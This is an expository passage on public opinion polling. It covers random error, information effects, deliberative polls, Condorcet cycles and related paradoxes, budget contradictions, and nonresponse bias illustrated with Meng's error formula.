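Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, argued for this view in detail, using hundreds of American surveys taken between 1935 and the late 1980s, and expanded the argument in a 1992 book, *The Rational Public*. They suggested that measurement errors and people's temporary changes of mind both cancel, because they fall on both sides of a question.

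The second kind of cancellation fits Zaller and Feldman's theory that people answer from whatever considerations come to mind. Suppose 60% of each person's considerations favour a policy, and everyone bases their answer on the first one they think of. About 48% of people would change their answer from one poll to the next, but both polls would show roughly 60% in favour.

Page and Shapiro found 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked at least twice. On 58% of them, opinion moved by less than six percentage points, the smallest change they could confidently tell apart from sampling error. Of the 556 significant changes they found, 44% were smaller than 10 points and only 13% were as large as 20 or 30 points. Most of those larger changes took many years.

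Opinion seldom swung back and forth. Page and Shapiro counted a question as fluctuating if the result moved significantly in opposite directions within two years, or changed three or more times within four years. Pollsters had asked 173 questions often enough to check, and 31 of them (18%) fluctuated. These findings are about opinions on policies, and Page and Shapiro did not claim that the popularity of presidents or candidates was as stable.

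Page and Shapiro also argued that opinion changed for understandable reasons. They traced nearly all of the 556 changes to events, news or gradual social change. Support for a military response tended to rise after reports of an attack on American forces, and support for spending on the space programme fell in recessions. More people accepted legal abortion as more women took jobs and as news spread that thalidomide and rubella caused birth defects.

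Researchers who used news to explain changes in polls admitted that the public's good sense was hard to quantify. It is also easy in hindsight to find news that seems to explain a change. A separate study of 80 questions, each repeated within weeks or months, is less open to this objection. Its researchers coded what television news had broadcast between the two surveys and found that it accounted for most of the change in opinion.

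### What random answers do to the total

The effect of guessing is easy to calculate. Suppose a share q of respondents have no opinion and guess, splitting evenly between yes and no. Among everyone else, a share s supports the policy. Then

poll result = (1 − q) × s + q/2

If 40% of respondents guess at random and 70% of the others support the policy, the poll shows 0.6 × 70% + 20%, or 62%. If support among people with an opinion then rises by 10 points to 80%, the poll shows 68%, an increase of only six points. Random guessing therefore does not alter which side leads or the direction of a change, but it multiplies both the lead and the change by 1 − q, the share of respondents who do not guess.

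The cancellation is incomplete because guessers still count towards the total and pull it towards 50%. Pollsters can't reverse the calculation because they don't know q. Guessing also makes real changes harder to detect. The margin of error on the difference between two polls of 1,000 people is about 4.4 points. If 40% of respondents guess, opinion among the rest has to move by more than seven points to move the total by 4.4.

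This complicates Page and Shapiro's evidence, because guessers make a total look stable. If 70% of people guess, which was Converse's estimate for a typical question, a 20-point change among the other 30% moves the total by only six points. Page and Shapiro replied that if people were just tossing mental coins, results would always be near 50–50, whereas real results vary widely and include large majorities. This is a good reply, because if 70% guessed evenly, every result would fall between 35% and 65%. In the 1979 experiment on question order, 84% of Americans said abortion should be legal when there was a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby, so at most 32% could have been guessing evenly.

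### When the guesses lean one way

All of this assumes that guesses split evenly. If a share g of the guessers say yes, the formula becomes

poll result = (1 − q) × s + q × g

Suppose 40% of respondents guess and the other 60% have an opinion. If 55% of those with an opinion support a policy and 35% of the guessers say yes, the poll shows 47% support, with 33% from people with an opinion and 14% from guessers. A majority in favour therefore appears as a minority. In this example, even a slight lean towards no among the guessers would be enough, since the majority disappears if fewer than 42.5% of them say yes.

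Earlier experiments suggest that people's guesses often lean in the same direction. When Tourangeau and Rasinski asked about inflation first, support for the obscure Monetary Control Bill more than doubled. The people who changed their answers had all taken the inflation questions as a clue about the bill, so their guesses shifted together instead of cancelling out.

A lean can also last for decades. The gap between support for spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor" stayed at around 44 points for 20 years. Stable results are therefore better evidence that a poll can track changes in opinion than that it measures the level of support accurately. If the lean changes, the trend will be wrong too. In the example above, a 10-point shift among the guessers would move the total by four points, even if nobody with an opinion had changed their mind.

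#### The jury theorem

Page and Shapiro also appealed to a theorem about juries that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a question has a correct answer and each person judges it independently, with a better than even chance of being right. If that chance is 51%, a majority of 1,001 people will be right about 74% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98% of the time. Page and Shapiro extended the idea to judgments about whether a policy would serve a person's own interests or the common good.

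The same arithmetic can work against the majority. If each person has a 49% chance of being right, a majority of 10,001 will be wrong about 98% of the time. The theorem also fails if people make the same mistake for the same reason. The political scientist Larry Bartels, in *The Irrational Electorate*, argues that this usually happens in politics, where millions of voters can misunderstand the same fact or respond to the same advertisement.

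He gives an example from research on candidates' faces. A team led by the psychologist Alex Todorov asked people to rate candidates' competence from photographs alone. The candidates who looked more competent were considerably more likely to have won their elections, and a follow-up study found that the advantage was greatest among poorly informed voters and those who saw the most political advertising. Voters who know little about the candidates apparently use some of the same clues, so their choices do not split evenly.

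Mistakes about facts can also tend in one direction. In a 1988 survey, most strong Democrats said inflation had got worse under President Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. In 1996, most Republicans said the budget deficit had grown under President Clinton, although it had shrunk from $255 billion to $22 billion. Some respondents may have been expressing disapproval of the president instead of a belief about the economy. Either way, the errors would cancel only if the other party's supporters exaggerated the good news to the same extent.

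Page and Shapiro recognised that misinformation could also cause shared mistakes. They thought the public reacted sensibly to the information it received, but that officials and the media sometimes gave it false information, especially about foreign affairs. One of their examples was the government's deception over the Gulf of Tonkin incident, which led to a wider war in Vietnam. People who reacted sensibly to a false report would all have erred in the same direction.

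### Estimating what an informed public would think

In the calculation with s and q, the total reflects the views of people who have an opinion. But the people who guess might have different interests, and might still disagree with them if better informed. Errors can then fail to cancel even when every guess is random. In an invented example, half the public rents, half owns a home, and a poll asks about a limit on rents.

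| | Renters | Owners |
|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 20% | 60% |
| Support among the well informed | 70% | 40% |
| Support among the others, who guess | 50% | 50% |
| Support in the poll | 54% | 44% |

The poll shows 49% in favour overall. If the less informed renters and owners became well informed and came to agree with the well-informed members of their own group, support would be 55%. Counting only the well informed gives 47.5%, which is even further from 55%, because three-quarters of them are owners.

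An information effect is the difference between the poll result and the estimate for a fully informed public. Here it is 49 − 55, or −6 points.

In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, Althaus argues that real polls have this problem because political knowledge is scarce and unevenly spread. In a 1992 survey, nearly nine in ten Americans could identify Dan Quayle as vice president, but only a quarter could identify Tom Foley as Speaker of the House. Only 57% knew that the Republicans were the more conservative party. In a 1998 article, Althaus estimated information effects for more than 40 policy questions. He concludes that collective opinion sometimes seems to reflect what the people want but frequently does not, and that some groups' views count for more than others' as a result.

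#### Bartels's estimates

Bartels applied the method to presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 in *Uninformed votes* (1996). He used surveys in which interviewers had rated how well informed each person seemed. He used a statistical model to estimate how characteristics such as age, income, race and religion were related to the vote among well-informed and poorly informed people. He then predicted how everyone would have voted if fully informed. The model assumes, for example, that a poorly informed Catholic homeowner would come to vote like a well-informed Catholic homeowner who was similar in other ways.

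A person's estimated chance of voting for a given candidate differed from the fully informed estimate by about 10 percentage points on average. Bartels describes voters' actual choices as about halfway between fully informed choices and coin tosses. The average gap in the election results was only three points, so much of the individual error canceled.

The errors that did not cancel favored incumbents and Democrats. Incumbents did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democrats almost two points better. Bartels suggested that incumbents benefit because people who know little about politics are reluctant to support an unfamiliar challenger. In four of the six elections, the gap between the actual result and the estimated fully informed result was large enough to be strong evidence that the errors had not fully cancelled.

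Three points is more than enough to change the winner of a close election, but it would matter little in a poll showing 65% support for a policy. Policy questions may also have larger information effects than elections, because a ballot lists each candidate's party, while a question about a bill often gives no such clue.

#### Would information really change people's minds?

Bartels and Althaus compared people who already knew a lot about politics with people who knew little, and attributed the remaining difference to knowledge. They did not test whether giving people information changed their opinions. People who follow politics may have different personalities and values from people of the same age, income and religion who don't. If so, teaching the second group more about politics would not make them agree with the first.

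Surveys of the five presidential elections from 1992 to 2008 give some support to this objection. The number of adults in a person's household has no obvious connection with how that person votes, so using it in place of political knowledge in a model like Bartels's should show no effect. But household size significantly improved the model's fit in three of the five elections. A model with so many personal characteristics can apparently make an irrelevant measure look important. Changing people's scores for egalitarian and authoritarian values also produced predictions similar to those from making everyone fully informed. This suggests that some of the apparent effect of knowledge may come from knowledgeable people's values.

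Knowledge can also make some errors worse. Bartels notes that mistaken beliefs like the ones Democrats had about inflation are often most common among otherwise well-informed people, because they hear more of what their party's leaders would like to be true. A fully informed public might therefore be more partisan but not necessarily more accurate.

The size of the effect on elections is uncertain too. Bartels's method estimates how people would vote if they knew more, but not whether more of them would turn out. In a model that includes both decisions, greater knowledge mainly raises turnout and strengthens the preferences people already have. Some people change their vote, but these changes largely cancel out.

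Experiments that give people information avoid the problem of comparing different kinds of people, but their results conflict. Martin Gilens found in 2001 that specific facts about a policy changed people's views of it. In other experiments, including one Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published in 2010, corrections often failed to change people's beliefs.

### Who says "don't know"?

Pollsters could try to remove the guessers by making it easy to say "don't know". This would work if the people who chose that answer had no opinion, or if their opinions resembled everyone else's.

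Berinsky (1999), in *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, tested this with a sensitive question from the 1992 American National Election Studies. The question was whether the federal government should see to it that black and white children went to the same schools. Interviewers first asked people if they had been concerned enough about the issue to take a side, then asked those who said yes for their view. In the sample, 35.3% expressed no opinion, and 49.4% of those who gave one were in favour. Berinsky suspected that some opponents had avoided the question because they were afraid of sounding racist.

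Berinsky modelled two decisions together: whether to answer the question about integration, and which side to take. He controlled for measured factors such as education, race and interest in politics, then estimated whether the unmeasured factors behind the two decisions were correlated. A correlation of zero would have meant that, after these controls, staying silent was unrelated to opposing integration. The estimate was 0.75, which meant that people who answered were more likely to support integration than similar people who did not. Correcting for this lowered estimated support from 49.4% to 35.9%.

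This correction is large. If 35.9% is right for the whole sample, only about 11% of the people who gave no opinion were in favour. The correction also depends on assumptions that are hard to test. The model assumes that a person's level of political information affects whether they answer but does not directly affect their view of integration. Research on information effects suggests that knowledge may affect both.

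Berinsky checked the method against the 1989 election for mayor of New York, in which David Dinkins, who was black, ran against Rudolph Giuliani, who was white. A poll that ended the day before the election had Dinkins on 45.9%, Giuliani on 35.4% and 14% undecided. Dinkins therefore had 56.4% of the support for the two main candidates, but he won only 51.2% of their combined vote. Berinsky's model predicted 55.3% without the correction and 51.8% with it.

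The corrected figure is very close, which supports the idea that many voters who said they were undecided actually supported Giuliani. But this is only one election, and the poll could have been wrong in the same way if truly undecided voters had chosen Giuliani at the last minute.

People also say "don't know" because they know little about a subject, and this is more common among people with lower incomes and among minorities. Offering the option therefore gives more weight to better-off respondents. For instance, if poorer people are more likely to favour a welfare programme, the poll will understate support for it. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) argue that the option can also change the apparent difference of opinion between better-informed and less-informed groups.

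### Informing a sample and polling it again

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed a more direct way to find out what an informed public might think. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample, give the participants briefing material and bring them together to discuss the issues in small groups. They then ask the same questions again. This changes what people know, whereas Bartels's method estimates what would happen if they knew more.

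*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on one of the largest American examples, "America in One Room". In 2019 the organisers brought together more than 500 randomly selected registered voters from across the country for a weekend to discuss five major issues. Before arriving, the voters rated 49 policy proposals, and Democrats and Republicans were extremely far apart on 26 of them. By the end of the weekend, the two groups had moved closer on 22 of the 26, and 19 of those changes were statistically significant.

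A separate control group answered the same questions before and after the weekend but did not attend. The researchers had focused on the proposals with the most extreme disagreement, and unusually large gaps tend to be smaller when measured again because some of their original size was due to chance. News could also have brought the parties closer during those days. Both explanations would apply to the control group too, so comparing the groups helps to rule them out.

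The comparison does not show which part of the weekend mattered. The participants read briefings, heard arguments and met people they might never otherwise have talked to. Low-income people talked with corporate executives, and conservative professionals talked with people who were homeless. Larry Diamond, one of the researchers, thought these meetings had created empathy. If he is right, some of the change came from getting to know other people, and studying the same facts at home would not have produced it.

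The result is also weaker evidence of a change in collective opinion than it may seem. Suppose support for a proposal falls from 80% to 70% among Democrats and rises from 20% to 30% among Republicans. The gap between the parties shrinks from 60 points to 40, but if the parties are the same size, overall support is 50% both times. A weekend of discussion can change many people's minds without changing overall support, as the cancellation argument would predict.

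In *Knowledge and collective preferences*, Sturgis (2003) applied the two ways of estimating informed opinion, the statistical method and the deliberative poll, to the same respondents and got broadly similar results. Political awareness strongly influenced individuals' opinions, but its effect on the totals was mostly modest, though substantial on a minority of issues.

This agreement partly answers the objection that the statistical method only picks up the values of people who follow politics. The participants in a deliberative poll had the same personalities before and after, so something else must have changed their opinions. The answer is incomplete because two methods can agree on the total while disagreeing about which individuals would change their minds. But the agreement fits Bartels's finding that individual errors are large and mostly cancel, leaving a smaller error in one direction.

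#### Do the changes last, and could they spread?

Participants in "America in One Room" moderated their views in the short run but ultimately returned to their old ones, according to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a teaching page from the Hoover Institution at Stanford. This resembles the experiments in which the effect of competing arguments faded within weeks. At home, people hear the same news and talk to the same friends as before, which may bring their old considerations back to mind.

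Even so, the weekend seems to have had some lasting effects. PolicyEd reports that participants were more likely to take part in civic life in the long run. About a year later, they also differed significantly from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they voted. Their views on particular policies could have drifted back while they stayed more interested in politics, and that interest may have affected their votes.

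The cost and effort of a deliberative poll limit how many people can take part. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, explore whether automated moderation could extend the process to far more of the public. Unless many more people can take part, participants become less typical of the public as they learn more, because everyone else has missed the discussion. Their final answers may be a good guide to what voters would think after a weekend of argument, but a politician facing an election next month has to deal with voters who haven't taken part in those discussions.

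## Can a public contradict itself when none of its members does?

Poll results can conflict even when everyone has firm, consistent views and pollsters record them perfectly. The majority on one question may contain different people from the majority on another, so the two majorities' views need not be consistent with each other. Conflicting results therefore do not prove that respondents were confused, uninformed or swayed by the wording, which are the usual explanations.

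### Majorities that run in a circle

Suppose a town can build an arena, a bus station or a clinic on an empty site. Its residents fall into three groups, each with a clear ranking of the options.

| Share of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Arena | Bus station | Clinic |
| 33% | Bus station | Clinic | Arena |
| 32% | Clinic | Arena | Bus station |

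The arena beats the bus station by 67% to 33%, and the bus station beats the clinic by 68% to 32%. But the arena loses to the clinic by 65% to 35%, although a consistent ranking would put the arena ahead. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle, named after the French mathematician.

A pollster who asked about only two of the options would find a majority of about two to one, whichever two they chose, and the result would look decisive. If the town held a vote between two options and then put the winner against the third, the third would always win. More interviews or better wording would not remove the contradiction, because polling error does not cause it.

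An option that beats every other in head-to-head comparisons is called a Condorcet winner. In a cycle, no such option exists.

### The Brexit options

By the start of 2019, Britain's main options after the 2016 referendum were remaining in the European Union, accepting the deal negotiated by Theresa May's government, and leaving with no deal. Kaye (2019), in *Deal > Remain > No-deal > Deal*, argued that polls showed a cycle in which majorities preferred the deal to remaining, remaining to no deal, and no deal to the deal. If so, a newspaper could have presented any of the three as the public's choice by choosing which two to compare.

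The evidence for this cycle was thin. Kaye pieced it together from different polls, and only "a few" of them put the deal ahead of remaining. Differences in samples and wording can produce an apparent cycle even if no single group of respondents would. A proper test has the same respondents rank all the options. Kaye also cited a Deltapoll survey that did this, and in it the deal beat both other options.

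In March 2019, YouGov asked people to rank four outcomes, the fourth of which was a softer Brexit with closer ties to the EU. The polling archive What UK Thinks has the results under *In order of what you want to happen, how would you rank* (2019).

| Outcome | Ranked first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remain | 46% | 6% | 7% | 42% |
| May's deal | 14% | 28% | 46% | 12% |
| No deal | 27% | 15% | 18% | 41% |

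Remain led no deal by 19 points on first choices, although more than half of respondents put some form of Brexit first. Few people loved May's deal, but few put it last. A softer Brexit that kept Britain in the single market and customs union was even more of a compromise. When YouGov asked about it in June, 16% ranked it first, 50% second and only 5% last, according to What UK Thinks' *With 1 being your most preferred outcome and 4 your least preferred* (2019).

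In head-to-head comparisons, the softer Brexit beat each of the other three options, so there was no cycle at the top. But a poll that offered only Remain and no deal would have shown Remain narrowly ahead. The alternative vote, which repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes, would have eliminated the softer Brexit first and May's deal next, leaving the same two options, with Remain ahead.

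The percentages in the table do not settle every pairing. The 46% who put Remain first preferred it to May's deal, and the 42% who put it last preferred the deal, so the outcome depends on the other 13% or so, who put Remain second or third. Readers can work out the winner only if the pollster publishes how many people gave each complete ranking.

### How often do cycles happen?

Cycles are very rare in national elections. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) used surveys taken after 253 elections in 59 countries. Respondents had rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and the study converted each person's ratings into a ranking. It found one apparent cycle among the leading candidates, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, but weighting the sample removed it. Of all 8,099 possible sets of three parties or candidates, five contained a cycle.

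Most voters judge parties largely by how close the parties are to them on a left–right scale, which makes cycles unlikely. If everyone supports an option less the further it is from their own position, hardly anyone ranks the middle option last. But the town's cycle requires each of the three options to be the last choice of a large group.

Cycles are rare even when results are close. In the survey of the 2017 Dutch election, 342 respondents preferred the centrist party D66 to the conservative VVD and 327 preferred the VVD, while the VVD led the Greens by 376 to 368. Reversing both leads would have created a cycle. But most people who would help reverse one lead would leave the other unchanged or widen it. The only strict ranking that works against both leads puts the Greens first, the VVD second and D66 third, and just 50 of the 938 respondents held it.

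D66 was the Condorcet winner in that survey, though it won only 12% of the actual vote. Conversely, Vicente Fox won the most votes in Mexico's 2000 presidential election, but in Barbaro and Kurella's data he lost to each of his main rivals head to head.

Earlier research found likely cycles in the 1994 Danish election and the 2016 American one, but ballots, like surveys, usually show a Condorcet winner. *BallotRank* (2026) reports one in all but two of 538 American elections in which voters ranked the candidates.

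Condorcet winners are less common on subjects without a left–right scale. The same paper found one in only 74% of 22,309 polls set up by users of a free voting website. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found one in 86% of rankings of many kinds, but in only 37% of rankings of cities. Some of the missing winners are due to ties, because in another 28% of the city rankings at least one option lost no comparisons but tied at least one. A poll on what to do with an empty site may therefore be more likely to produce a cycle than a poll on parties.

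### Accepting the reasons and rejecting the conclusion

Opinions other than rankings can also become contradictory when combined. For example, three people might be deciding whether their city should build a tram line. They agree that the city should build it only if it is affordable and would cut traffic.

| | Affordable? | Would cut traffic? | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
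| Person 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Person 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each person's answers are consistent, yet a majority accepts each reason for building the tram line and a majority opposes building it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If a poll asked only about cost and traffic, a journalist could reasonably infer that two-thirds of the public wanted the line, when two-thirds were against it.

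List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that this problem extends beyond a few examples. No method for combining judgments can guarantee consistent answers on connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent set of individual views, gives everyone equal influence and treats every statement by the same rule. The city could ask about the reasons and work out the conclusion, or ask about the tram directly and ignore the reasons. Both procedures are defensible, but here they lead to opposite decisions.

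This dilemma has a solution similar to the one for cycles. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that the dilemma disappears if people can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. No such line exists in the tram example, because the only person who wants to build the tram would have to stand at one end, and one of the other two questions would then have a "no" between two "yes" answers.

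### Lower taxes, more spending and a smaller deficit

Polls on public finances are the best-known case of a public that seems to want the impossible. Majorities can favour lower taxes, more spending and a smaller deficit, even if each voter understands that cutting taxes and spending more will increase the deficit. In this example, three equal groups each propose a budget whose changes, in billions of pounds, add up correctly.

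| | Taxes | Spending | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | −10 | +10 | +20 |
| Group 2 | −10 | −30 | −20 |
| Group 3 | +30 | +10 | −20 |
| **Two-thirds want** | **Lower** | **Higher** | **Lower** |
| **Average** | **+3.3** | **−3.3** | **−6.7** |

Nobody holds all three of the majority's views. Averaging coherent budgets always produces a coherent budget, but the average here raises taxes and cuts spending, and two-thirds of the public oppose each change.

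A simple sum shows when individuals must be contradicting themselves. If nobody holds more than two of the three views, the three percentages can total at most 200. Anything above that is the smallest share of people who must hold all three:

minimum share holding all three = a + b + c − 200

If three proposals each have 60% support, it is possible that no respondent wants all three, because the support totals 180% and respondents who each want only two could account for up to 200%. If each proposal has 70% support, the total is 210%, so at least 10% of respondents want all three.

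Support for two contradictory views can't total more than 100 per cent unless some people hold both, so any two majorities must overlap. Prospect's *Taxing questions* described British polls from 2024 in which clear majorities wanted higher taxes to pay for better services, but clear majorities also wanted the chancellor to put lower taxes before higher spending. Some people must have contradicted themselves, unless differences in the questions or the samples explain the result.

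#### How many people want something for nothing?

Large majorities in many countries want more spending. *What Are the Economic Consequences of Aligning Policies with Public Opinion?* (Lindqvist, Persson and Sundell, 2025) combined international surveys with data on government budgets. Among Americans in 2016, those who wanted more spent on education outnumbered those who wanted less by 75 percentage points. The margin was 58 points for health and 23 for the military. Americans also leaned by about 50 points towards lower taxes on low and middle incomes, and by 27 points towards higher taxes on high incomes. A separate survey by the think tank American Compass found that 84% agreed that the deficit was a serious problem that called for "even painful steps".

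But many of the people who want more spending have someone in mind to pay for it. Across the countries Lindqvist and colleagues studied, 42.4% of respondents would raise taxes on high incomes only. Another 49.2% would not raise taxes on any income group, so at most 49.2% could want more spending and a smaller deficit with no tax rise for anyone. The true share is lower, because some of these respondents would cut spending.

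Others think the money is already there. Welch, in *The "more for less" paradox*, questioned more than 900 residents of one American state in 1983. As a group they wanted more services and lower taxes, but many expected to pay for the services by moving money from elsewhere in the budget or by charging fees. Welch concluded that the desire for a "free lunch" was less common than the totals suggested. Respondents may have overestimated how much money governments can find this way, but that would be a factual mistake, not a contradiction. Barnes, Blumenau and Lauderdale, in *Measuring Attitudes towards Public Spending using a Multivariate Tax Summary Experiment*, reviewed the later research and judged that voters' failure to make trade-offs is "more widely lamented than documented".

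In one British YouGov survey, 56% said the government was spending too little on services, yet when asked how it should balance the books, 44% chose spending cuts, 23% tax rises and 12% more borrowing. Because 56 and 44 add up to exactly 100, it is possible that nobody both said spending was too low and chose cuts. Some people probably did, but the published totals cannot show how many.

A government that followed the majority on each issue separately would still run up debt. Lindqvist and colleagues scored how closely changes in spending matched what the public wanted in each area. Moving from no match to a perfect match was associated with a fall in the government's balance of about 2.2% of GDP. They do not claim that public opinion caused the deficits, and the surveys did not require respondents to balance a budget.

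### Winning the election and losing every issue

Elections bundle issues, which creates a further gap between issue polls and votes. In 1976 the political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt described Ostrogorski's paradox, which they named after an early critic of mass parties. In their example, which Drutman explains in *The Paradoxical Reason Republicans Win Elections Despite Unpopular Policies*, a Red party and a Black party take opposite sides on three issues. The table shows which party each group of voters agrees with.

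| Share of voters | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Red | Black | Black | Black |
| 20% | Black | Red | Black | Black |
| 20% | Black | Black | Red | Black |
| 40% | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| **Total** | **60% Red** | **60% Red** | **60% Red** | **60% Black** |

Everyone votes for the party they agree with on most issues. Black wins easily, even though on each issue 60% of voters reject its position. This happens because Red's support is concentrated in people who agree with it on all three issues. Agreement on two would have been enough to win their votes, so their agreement on the third gains Red no extra votes.

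If voters care equally about each issue, there is a limit to this. Anyone who votes for Black agrees with Red on less than half of the issues, so if such people are at least half of the electorate, Red's average support across the issues must be below 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 100%, or 75%. The limit does not apply when voters care more about some issues than others. Suppose each of the three Black groups sides with Black on just one issue, a different one for each group, and votes on that issue alone. Red then has 80% support on every issue but loses by 60% to 40%.

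Drutman looked for the paradox in American survey data from before the 2024 election on abortion, healthcare, immigration and the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. More people agreed with the Democrats on all four issues (27.2%) than with the Republicans on all four (15.1%). But people who sided with the Republicans on three issues backed Donald Trump by 70.2% to 4.4%, while those who sided with the Democrats on three backed Joe Biden by only 54.2% to 21%. People who agreed with each party on two issues preferred Trump.

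This is a partial case at most. When all four issues are counted equally, the Democrats still come out ahead with 54% of voters, so bundling narrowed their lead but did not reverse it. The rest of the gap came from how voters weighed the issues, or from matters outside the four, such as the economy. A different four issues might have favoured the Republicans.

A winning party therefore cannot assume that most voters support any particular item in its manifesto. Its opponents make the same mistake if they add up favourable issue polls and conclude that the party with the more popular policies should have won.

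### Asking for rankings, trade-offs and packages

Rankings let a pollster check for a cycle and find a compromise that first choices alone would not show. If there is a cycle, the pollster can only report it, because further questions about the same options will not produce a winner.

Trade-off questions make people say what they would give up. When YouGov asked about taxes and services together, 32% of Britons wanted more of both, 30% wanted no change and 18% wanted less of both. So while 56% thought spending was too low, only 32% would accept higher taxes to increase it. *Individuals, Institutions, and Public Preferences over Public Finance* (Hansen, 1998) used similar questions about taxes, spending and deficits in the United States and found opinion "remarkably well structured" and strongly in favour of leaving things as they were.

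The public's answer depends on which trade-off the pollster offers. In YouGov's *Where do Britons stand on tax and spending*, from 2025, avoiding cuts to services was the most popular of three priorities, at 37%, and avoiding more borrowing was the least popular, at 16%. But Ipsos' *Share of Britons backing personal tax cuts grows*, from 2026, found that 44% would reduce borrowing even if it meant spending less on services, while 33% would borrow more to spend more. Opinion may have changed between the polls, and their wording differed, so they don't prove that the public's preferences form a cycle. Even so, they rank protecting services and limiting borrowing in opposite orders, so quoting only one could mislead readers about what the public wants the government to prioritise.

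Some surveys go further and ask for a whole budget. The Program for Public Consultation's *National Survey Finds Americans Favor a Federal Budget Completely Different* describes a 2025 exercise in which 1,214 adults set taxes and spending while a running total showed the effect on the deficit. The majority's choices cut the deficit by $703 billion, more than 90% of it through tax increases. The majority was far from wanting benefits without paying for them, although the respondents came from opt-in panels and read briefings and arguments first. Lindqvist and colleagues also note that people probably form their budget preferences while doing such a task, so the results may not describe what they thought beforehand.

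The $703 billion also combines the changes that majorities chose on separate items. As with the tram, a majority can back every part of a package and reject the whole. Pollsters can guard against this by asking people about complete packages. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between packages whose features vary at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters. The London School of Economics published one on Brexit in which each person compared six pairs of possible deals, giving nearly 20,000 choices in all.

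Barnes and colleagues adapted the method to the British budget. They showed people the current budget beside an alternative that changed three areas of spending and sometimes the level of tax, with the sums always balancing. From these choices they estimated that the public would, on average, pay more tax for large increases in spending on the main services. They then asked a new sample to choose between the estimated package and the existing budget. More people chose the package than the existing budget, but by a smaller margin than predicted.

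## Who is missing from the sum, and how do pollsters make up for them?

Even a pollster who words questions well, varies their order and asks about whole packages hears only from people who agree to answer. If those people differ from everyone else on the subject of the poll, the total will be wrong. Researchers call this error nonresponse bias.

### How few people answer

AP-NORC's July 2026 poll had an overall response rate of 7.4%, and some other American polls have lower rates. In August 2026 Pew invited 5,602 members of its standing panel to take a survey, and 92% did. But most of the people Pew had asked to join the panel had never signed up or had since dropped out. When they are included, the response rate was 3%, according to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026). In a national poll from January 2026, interviewers called or texted more than 86,000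 registered voters to get 1,625 interviews, a rate of under 2%, according to a method note reposted by the forum user Postimo.

Pollsters can get more people to respond by making more effort to reach them. For the reference survey it uses to check its other polls, Pew had invitations mailed to people's homes, then had paper questionnaires sent to those who had not replied online. The letters also gave a number people could call to be interviewed by phone. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026) reports that 5,511 people took part, nearly half of them on paper. The response rate was 30%, but the survey took from January to June, which is too slow to follow a campaign.

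A low response rate does not make a poll wrong by itself. The bias depends on how different the missing people are:

bias = (1 − response rate) × (average of those who answer − average of those who do not)

Suppose approval of the president is five points lower among people who answer polls than among people who don't. A poll will then understate approval by 3.5 points if its response rate is 30%, and by about 4.9 points if its response rate is 3%, so a tenfold drop in the response rate adds less than a point and a half to the error. If the two groups have the same opinions, there is no bias at either response rate. The gap between the groups can also differ from question to question in the same poll.

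Pollsters can't use this formula to correct a result, because they never learn the average of the people who did not answer.

### Why a bigger sample does not solve the problem

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an equation that splits a poll's error into three parts:

error = ρ × √( (1 − f) / f ) × σ

The first part, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between answering the poll and holding the opinion. It is zero if supporters and opponents of a candidate are equally likely to end up in the sample. The letter f stands for the share of the population that the pollster interviews, which is much smaller than the response rate because pollsters contact only a small part of the population. The last part, σ, is the spread of opinion. For a yes-or-no question it is √( p(1 − p) ), where p is the share who would say yes, so it is 0.5 when opinion is evenly divided and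 smaller when one side dominates. The equation is an identity, so it holds for every sample, random or not.

In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) applied it to the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey of 60,000 American adults. For each adult in a target sample that mirrored census data, the organisers picked the most similar person among the pollster YouGov's volunteers. Chooi compared the share of respondents who supported Donald Trump in each state with his share of the vote. The correlation between voting for Trump and being in the sample averaged about −0.0044, so his voters were slightly less likely than other people to be included.

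That looks too small to matter. In Texas, however, the survey had 4,222 respondents and 11.38 million people voted, so f was 0.00037 and the middle part of the equation was 51.9. With σ at about 0.5, the average correlation gives

error = −0.0044 × 51.9 × 0.5 = −0.114

Trump's share would be about 11 points too low. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 1.5 points for 4,222 random interviews. To see how many random interviews would have been as accurate, Chooi used another result of Meng's:

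effective sample size = f / ( (1 − f) × ρ² )

For Texas this comes to at most 19. A random sample of 19 people would also typically miss by about 11 points.

The correlation is tiny because almost nobody in Texas took part, whichever candidate they supported. In an evenly divided state of the same size, the correlation would be −0.0044 if the survey reached 2.9 of every 10,000 Trump voters and 4.6 of every 10,000 other people. Other people would then be about 60% more likely than Trump voters to take part.

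These figures exaggerate the error in a published election poll. Chooi left out the survey's weights because they already used the 2024 result and would have hidden the problem. The calculation also includes respondents who did not vote, which lowers Trump's share of the sample but not his share of the vote. Among respondents who had voted, according to voting records, the average correlation was −0.0030. At that level, 4,222 interviews would be about as accurate as 41 random ones, which is still a 99% loss in effective sample size. Meng had found a stronger correlation of −0.0045 for Trump's voters in 2016.

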